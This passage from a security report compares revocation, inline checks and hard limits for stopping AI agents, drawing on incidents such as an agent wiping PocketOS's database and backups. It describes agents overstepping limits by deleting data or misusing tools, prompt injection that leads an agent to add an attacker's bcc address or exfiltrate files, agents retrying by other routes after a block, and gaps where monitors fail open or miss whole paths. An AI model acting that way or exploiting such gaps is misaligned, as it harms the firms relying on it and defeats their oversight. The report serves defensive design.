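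No revocation would have been fast enough. In ERNW's tests of Microsoft's services, even the quickest revocations took about ten seconds after someone triggered them. An automatic detector would have had to recognise the request as harmful and cut off access before Railway acted on it, which would have made it, in effect, a check before the action.

Disabling the agent's own identity would also have been the wrong step, because the request used PocketOS's token, which would have kept working for anyone who had a copy.

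PocketOS was lucky that its data was eventually recovered. Railway has since added a delay before deletions take effect, according to Particle's *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. A delay gives a customer time to notice a mistake, but somebody may have to cancel the queued deletion as well as revoke the token.

### Comparing the timelines

The table separates the two kinds of Drift token because their timelines differ.

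| Case | Harm begins | Harm noticed | Access cut | Stop confirmed | Would a faster cut have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, Salesforce tokens | 8 August 2025 | 20 August | 20 August | 30 September | No, the last known misuse was on 18 August |
| Drift, email tokens | 9 August 2025 | By 28 August | By 28 August | 30 September | Probably not, the only known misuse was on 9 August |
| Gainsight | 16 November 2025 | 19 November | 19 November | After Mandiant's investigation, on an unstated date | By less than a day |
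| Klue | 11 June 2026 | 12 June | From 12 June by Klue, and by 17 June at Salesforce | Unclear | By less than a day, if the misuse ended on 12 June |
| OpenClaw | About 23 February 2026 | Almost at once | When Yue reached the computer | At the same time | Yes |
| PocketOS | 24 April 2026 | After the deletion | Too late to matter | Does not apply | No |

When tokens were stolen, most of the harm happened before anyone noticed. In the earlier delay formula, the time before the order to cut access was days or weeks, and the time after it was probably hours at most. In the Drift case, confirming that access had been cut took longer, 41 days from the first revocation, but the known theft was over by then.

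The time to detection fell from 12 days in the Drift incident to 3 in the Gainsight incident and about 1 in the Klue incident, but three cases are too few to establish a trend. Salesforce and its partners may have become better at spotting stolen tokens, or the attackers may have worked faster and more noticeably.

The cases also can't show how often revocation succeeds. They became public because the damage was serious or the story was striking. A firm that disables its sales assistant after three wrong emails has little reason to announce it, so successful stops are probably much more common than reported.

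The companies' notices about the stolen tokens mostly give the date of revocation, not the time when the platform first refused a token. A customer that wants to measure the delay in its own case needs three times from the vendor: when someone ordered the revocation, when the platform first refused a request, and when the last harmful request succeeded. It could ask for a contractual right to this information, since a vendor may be reluctant to provide it during an incident.

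## Comparing revocation with blocking each action beforehand

The PocketOS deletion happened too fast for any revocation to stop it, but a check that refused the request would have prevented it. In the Drift breach, a check inside the chat agent would not have caught the attackers' requests, because they sent them from their own servers. An inline check works only on requests that pass through it, so where it is placed matters as much as how accurate it is.

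### Where a check can sit

| Location | What the check can read | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent platform | The conversation, earlier tool outputs, and the proposed tool call with its inputs | Agents that run on any other platform, including most outside and browser agents |
| A gateway for tool calls | The tool call and its inputs, but usually not the conversation | Vendor-hosted agents, browser agents, and calls that an outside agent makes directly |
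| A network proxy | Traffic from the firm's own machines, once the proxy has decrypted it | Vendor-hosted agents, and outside or browser agents that run in another company's cloud |
| The SaaS platform's own rules | The account, the record and the new values | The purpose of the request, and often whether an agent or a person made it |

Only the platform's own rules can cover all three arrangements, because every change has to reach the platform. If a CRM blocks discounts above 20 per cent without a manager's approval, it will block a 90 per cent discount whether it comes from a built-in agent, the sales assistant or clicks in a browser. The firm should still test that the rule applies to the vendor's own agent. Such rules can also check only definite conditions, such as the size of a discount, so they cannot catch a misleading sentence in an email.

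*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect. By its analysis, a gateway for web-based tool calls reliably covers only one of them, and a check built into the agent's own software covers five. A control in the operating system could cover 13, but it would detect only low-level events, such as a program opening a file, and could not identify the tool or task behind them.

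They then ran 15 scripted actions through real products while a separate sensor recorded what happened. A gateway and a built-in check together covered all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, which included writing files and opening network connections, took effect unchecked. ActPlane, the operating-system control they tested, missed all seven tool calls but checked all of the other eight actions except one network action. Using all three controls would therefore have left only one of the 15 actions unchecked.

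The scripted actions used only four of the 15 paths, so the rest of the analysis is untested. An action counted as "checked" if it passed through the control, whether or not the control made the right decision. Customers also can't install these products in a SaaS vendor's cloud.

One missed path is scheduled work, as in the nightly job example. When an agent hands work to a scheduler, neither a gateway nor a built-in check examines what the job does later.

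### Microsoft Copilot Studio's external check

Copilot Studio has a check inside the agent platform. A firm can connect an outside detector, such as Microsoft Defender, another vendor's product or one it has built itself. Each time the agent is about to use a tool, the check works as follows:

1. Copilot Studio sends the detector the user's recent messages, the outputs of earlier tools, the proposed tool and its inputs. It also sends the agent's stated reason for choosing the tool and the identities of the agent and user.
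2. The detector answers "allow" or "block", and can add a reason.
3. Copilot Studio runs the tool or refuses to.

In an example from Microsoft's guide for developers of detectors, a user asks an agent to email a customer called John Doe, and a tool has already looked up his address. The agent proposes an email with that address in the "to" field and a hacker's address in the "bcc" field. An activity log might show only that the agent sent an email. The detector can identify that the second address came from neither the user nor the lookup, and block the message.

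*SPILLWAY* (2026) describes a defence that needs little judgement to catch this. It looks up each proposed destination in a set of identities taken from earlier tool outputs. No attack got past it in the standard version of AgentDojo, a set of test tasks with planted instructions.

Other attacks take several steps, and the check may catch only the last. In one scenario from an article by Microsoft's security researchers, an insider plants instructions in a SharePoint document. The agent follows them and opens a confidential file that the insider has no right to read. Defender blocks the agent when it tries to email the contents outside the firm. The article's three scenarios illustrate the design, but they don't show how often Defender misses an attack.

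#### If the detector doesn't answer

The detector has one second to respond. When Microsoft launched the feature in September 2025, the agent went ahead with the action if it got no answer in that time, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *Copilot Studio Adds Near Real Time Security Controls for AI Agents* (2025). A check that allows the action in this case *fails open*, and one that refuses it *fails closed*.

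As of February 2026, Microsoft's guide for administrators seemed to contradict itself about what happens when a decision is late. One note stated that the tool runs if no decision arrives within a second. The same page described a setting, "Set error behavior", that covers both late answers and errors. By default it lets the agent respond, but administrators can choose "Block the query" instead.

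The note probably describes the default. In June 2026, the developer guide for detector vendors still said that a late answer counts as "allow" and didn't mention the setting. That is sensible advice for vendors, who can't rely on every customer to change the default, but it leaves some doubt about whether the setting applies to timeouts. A firm can test this by choosing "Block the query" and connecting a test detector that waits two seconds before answering. If the tool runs anyway, a late answer still counts as "allow" despite the setting.

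Palo Alto Networks' *Configure SaaS Agent Security as an External Threat Detection System* includes a test prompt that the detector always blocks. Sending the prompt confirms that a block reaches the agent, but it doesn't test what happens when the detector answers late.

#### Other gaps in the check

The check covers only agents that use generative orchestration, in which the model plans the steps. It skips "classic" agents, which have less freedom to improvise, so a firm that connects a detector may still have agents that the detector doesn't cover.

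Microsoft's pages also differ on what a block does. The administrator guide states that the agent stops processing and tells the user that it has blocked their message, while the developer guide states that the agent skips the tool. An unattended agent may have no user to tell, so the alert to the security team matters more. Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime* warns that if the firm hasn't connected the Microsoft 365 connector, Defender still blocks suspicious actions but the alerts don't appear in its portal. The security team may then not know to look for the email that caused the attack.

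It is unclear whether the feature has left preview. itelio, a German IT company, reposted a Microsoft notice that gave 10 December 2025 as the date of general availability, but the administrator guide still labelled the feature a preview two months later. Microsoft advises against using preview features in production, so a firm should ask whether the feature is still in preview for its own use.

### How the two approaches differ

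| | Inline blocking | Revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before the action takes effect | After someone decides to stop the agent, plus the revocation delay |
| Information needed | The content of the action, and preferably the task behind it | The identity to stop |
| Coverage | Actions that pass through the check | Requests that need the revoked access, but not work already accepted |
| A false alarm | Refuses one harmless action or ends one task | Stops a harmless agent |
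| Added delay in normal use | From milliseconds to seconds | None |
| Privacy | The detector receives messages and business data | Metadata is enough |
| If the control fails | The action goes ahead or stops, depending on the settings | The agent keeps its access until its tokens expire |

Inline blocking requires reading the user's request, because a valid token doesn't establish that the request supports a particular action (*Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, 2026). With Copilot Studio, another company may read the request, and Microsoft warns that the other company may store the data outside the customer's region. A firm that handles medical or legal records might reasonably decide against inline blocking for this reason.

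Inline blocking is still uncommon. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* cites a January survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. In the survey, 11 per cent said they automatically block an agent that acts outside its job, while 38 per cent wait for a person to approve the action and 24 per cent only log it.

False alarms vary widely between checks. *TACT-Bench* (2026) tested guards on agents in harmless conversations and in conversations where the user tried to misuse the agent. One guard blocked something in 2.6 per cent of the harmless conversations, and another did so in 24.7 per cent. After a block by the first guard, 91.7 per cent of conversations still ended safely, compared with 64.6 per cent for the second.

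The effect of added delay depends on how fast the agent works. A check that added one second to each of the sales assistant's actions would slow it from 20 actions a minute to 15. Check Point, a security company, claims that its own product takes less than 50 milliseconds, according to Help Net Security's *Check Point unveils AI Defense Plane* (2026), which would slow the assistant by less than 2 per cent. In the AgentDojo tests, *SPILLWAY* added under half a second to a whole task, while the other defences in the comparison added as much as 22.7 seconds. The fastest checks don't judge content. Khan's external gate, which added about a millisecond to each write, checks only whether an operator has cancelled the run.

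If the detector is down for ten minutes, a check that fails open lets 200 of the assistant's actions through unexamined, while one that fails closed stops the assistant for ten minutes. The right choice depends on what the agent can do. Copilot Studio lets administrators set the error behaviour separately for each environment, so a firm could put agents that email customers in an environment that blocks actions on error, and agents that only look things up in one that allows them.

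### How many harmful actions get through

Suppose that the sales assistant goes wrong and all of its 20 actions a minute are harmful. An inline check covers 80 per cent of its actions and misses 10 per cent of those. The number of harmful actions that take effect each minute is:

- Outside the check: 20 × 0.20 = 4
- Covered but missed: 20 × 0.80 × 0.10 = 1.6
- Total: 5.6

Now suppose the team takes 20 minutes to stop the assistant, as in the earlier estimate with a five-minute revocation delay. With revocation alone, the assistant completes 400 harmful actions in that time. Adding the check reduces the number to 5.6 × 20 = 112.

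If nobody stopped the assistant, the check alone would do worse than revocation alone, because it slows the damage without ending it. The check would let through the 400th harmful action after about 71 minutes, and 2,688 in an eight-hour day.

These percentages are invented, though not wildly optimistic. The check in the example blocks 72 per cent of harmful actions. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a guard that reduced the average success rate of attacks by 77.3 per cent on two benchmarks, while the agents' usefulness fell by 2.8 points. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks count successful attacks, not single actions. The example's 20 minutes may be too short for many firms. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* cites a survey by the monitoring company WanAware in which nine in ten IT leaders said they could root out rogue agents, but only 26 per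 cent thought they could measure the impact within minutes.

#### The independence assumption

The calculation makes two assumptions that are probably not quite true: that the check's misses are independent of one another, and that the check doesn't affect how long the team takes to stop the assistant.

An agent that has misunderstood something tends to repeat the same mistake, and a detector that accepts the mistake once will probably accept it every time. In the extreme case, the check catches every covered action in 90 per cent of incidents, leaving 80 harmful actions in each, and catches none in the other 10 per cent, leaving 400. The average is still 112, but a firm that plans for 112 would be badly prepared for the one incident in ten that has 400.

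The agent may also respond to a block by trying another route. If this reduced the check's coverage from 80 to 50 per cent, 11 harmful actions a minute would get through, or 220 in 20 minutes.

The check can delay the stop or speed it up. If it blocks the most obvious damage, people may take longer to notice the rest, but its blocks can also serve as an alarm. At 14.4 blocks a minute, the faulty assistant would reach ten blocks in about 42 seconds. If the check also refuses 1 per cent of harmless actions, a healthy assistant would average two blocks in ten minutes. If those false blocks were independent, it would reach ten within a ten-minute period only about once in 450 working days.

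A firm could therefore revoke the assistant's access automatically after ten blocks. With a revocation delay of five minutes, about 32 harmful actions would take effect instead of 112. The firm may have to build this connection itself. Okta, for example, states that policy violations and other signals from a running agent don't trigger its kill switch. Automatic revocation also wouldn't trigger in the tenth incident above, where the check blocks nothing.

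### Check Point's case for redirecting agents

When a control blocks an agent's action, the agent still has an unfinished task. Check Point argues that the control should then offer the agent a safe way to continue, and that a kill switch should be the last resort.

According to the Finnish technology site ETN, Check Point distinguishes agents that an attacker has hijacked from agents that pursue their own task too eagerly. A hijacked agent needs an immediate, automatic stop, because no person can react fast enough. Check Point believes overeager agents are much more common. Such an agent might delete files or use a tool it shouldn't when it meets an obstacle. Shutting it down also ends its useful work, perhaps halfway through a software migration, and users who lose their work too often will look for ways around the control. So Check Point compares each planned action with the original task,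 blocks the dangerous ones and suggests an alternative.

In Check Point's own experiments, offering agents an alternative prevented attacks about as well as plain blocking, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as they did with no security. ETN's report gives no figures and doesn't name a study, so readers can't tell how large the experiments were or which attacks they included. Check Point sells the kind of control it recommends.

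Academic research gives the idea better support. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tracks where an agent's data came from and gives the agent specific feedback when it breaks a rule. On the benchmark AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, and the agents completed more tasks than they did with no defence. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compares a bare refusal with one that names the broken rule and gives a hint. The more detailed refusal raised task success for four of the five models tested, and the agents repeated fewer blocked calls.

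An agent might respond to safety feedback by finding another harmful action. In *RAIL Guard* (2026), agents revised their plans 31 times after such feedback and never switched to a different unsafe tool call, but with so few attempts the true rate of switching could be as high as 9 per cent. *S³* (2026) found that plain blocking added substantially less computational overhead than redirecting the agent, because recovery requires further reasoning and checks.

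The strongest objection to blocking each action beforehand is that a hijacked agent may try again if the planted instruction remains in its memory. Straiker, which promotes kill switches, points out that an agent is still vulnerable after a guardrail has stopped one dangerous call. If a check misses each attempt independently with a probability of one in ten, an attacker has a 52 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in seven attempts.

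Check Point would stop a hijacked agent too, so the disagreement is mostly about how to tell the two kinds apart. When the check blocks an action, both look like an agent asking for something it shouldn't have. The firm can use the type of action as a rough guide. If the sales assistant proposes a discount above its limit, the check can block it and return the limit. If the assistant tries to send the customer list to an address that isn't in its task, the firm should stop the assistant before investigating.

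### Limits that need no detection

A detector can be wrong, and a team can be slow. Some limits hold in either case because they don't depend on recognising harm.

An *allowlist* names the operations that an agent may perform and refuses everything else. Built In's *Does Your AI Agent Need a Kill Switch?*, an opinion piece, favours allowlists over detectors that estimate probabilities, because a harmful action that looks legitimate can get past such detectors. An allowlist that is too broad has the same weakness. For example, one that permits any "update a deal" operation also permits a 90 per cent discount, so an allowlist should also limit the values an agent can set.

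A *cap* limits the total number of operations, for example in a day. Caps work best on rare actions. The sales assistant might send 3,840 emails in a normal eight-hour day, so a daily cap would have to be around 4,000, and a faulty assistant could send wrong prices all day without reaching it. But if the assistant normally deletes three records a day, a daily cap of ten would stop a faulty one after ten deletions. Each kind of action should therefore have its own cap. If the count resets every night, a faulty assistant could still delete 70 records in a week without anyone noticing, so when it reaches a cap on a dangerous action, the block should stay until a person lifts it.

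A *rate limit* restricts the number of operations per minute. It gives the team time but doesn't prevent harm. If the CRM and mail service together accepted only 5 actions a minute from the assistant, it could take 100 harmful actions in the 20 minutes before revocation, slightly fewer than the 112 with the inline check. It would also work at a quarter of its normal speed. A limit just above the usual rate wouldn't slow normal work and would still stop sudden bursts. A gateway can enforce the limit, and IT Brew quotes a security researcher who recommends using a gateway to look for spikes in call rates and unusually large data pulls.

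An *expiring permission* ends at a set time and the agent can't renew it, unlike a short-lived token, which the agent can replace for as long as the grant lasts. If the assistant needs access to the price list only for a two-hour task, the access should end when the task does. Expiry is too slow to stop an agent making 20 harmful changes a minute, but it helps against a theft that nobody notices.

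A *hold* delays an irreversible action. Suppose the mail service holds the assistant's external emails for 30 minutes before sending them. If the team needs 5 minutes to check the records, 10 to decide and 10 to find an administrator, it can delete the queue after 25 minutes, before the first wrong email leaves. Revocation alone wouldn't delete the queued emails. The assistant also must not have permission to release its own emails.

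An action can instead be held until a person reviews it. *LivePI* (2026) tests a policy that allows a tool call, blocks it or sends it for human review. Strands Agents' *Lesson 7*, a tutorial for an agent-building toolkit, describes a similar choice between letting a call proceed, returning it to the model with guidance, and pausing for a human. Human review is practical if few actions need it. If one in 200 of the assistant's actions needed review, people would review six an hour.

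### Which combination suits each arrangement

| Arrangement | Before each action | Limits | To stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor-hosted agent | The vendor's own check, set to block on error | Platform rules on values, and caps on rare actions | The vendor's off switch |
| Outside agent | A gateway that the agent can't avoid | Rate limits, expiring permissions, and holds on external email | Disable its identity and revoke its tokens |
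| Browser agent | A check on each click, if the operator offers one | A separate account with few rights, and holds on the platform | End the browser process or the session |

A customer using a vendor-hosted agent depends on the vendor for the check, the log and the off switch, so it should ask about all three before buying. Platform rules are especially useful here because the customer writes them itself and they still apply if the detector fails.

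An outside agent gives the customer the most options, but the gateway does little if the agent can call the CRM directly. The customer can prevent this by having the CRM accept the agent's token only from the gateway's address. The same restriction would stop a thief who used a copied token from another address, as it did for Okta in the Drift case. The sales assistant is an outside agent, so its firm could refuse large discounts in the CRM, hold external email for half an hour, and revoke the assistant's access automatically after ten blocked actions.

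Browser agents are the hardest to check because the effect of a click depends on the page. *OSGuard* (2026) describes a guard that receives the user's instruction, the current screen and the proposed action. The guard either allows the action or blocks it as unrelated or unsafe. If it blocks the action, it explains why and the agent proposes another. Only a party that controls the agent's software can add such a guard. Without one, the firm should give the agent its own account on the platform, so that ending the session doesn't lock out an employee. That account shouldn't be able to do anything the firm can't undo.
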